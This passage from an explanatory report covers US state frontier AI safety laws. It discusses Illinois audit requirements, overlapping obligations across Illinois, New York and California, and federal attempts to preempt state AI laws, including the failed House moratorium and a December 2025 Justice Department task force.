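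Illinois considered requiring third-party audits, a part of SB 1047 that California had abandoned. Bommasani and colleagues described an Illinois bill under which frontier companies would publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits, and Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that legislators from both parties had introduced audit requirements in Illinois and Michigan. Illinois had its own frontier safety law by 2026, so a company working there, in New York and in California now has three laws to follow, the outcome the California Chamber of Commerce and OpenAI had warned about. The laws are similar, so a company can often use the same safety plan to satisfy more than one of them, which reduces the cost of compliance.

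Free-market groups increasingly asked Congress to override the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thierer had promoted a shorter version of the ban. Albergotti reported that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason for a federal block on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Many of the bill's critics had asked Newsom to leave frontier AI to the federal government, but Trump's order did not create the federal safety rules that OpenAI had said should replace state laws.
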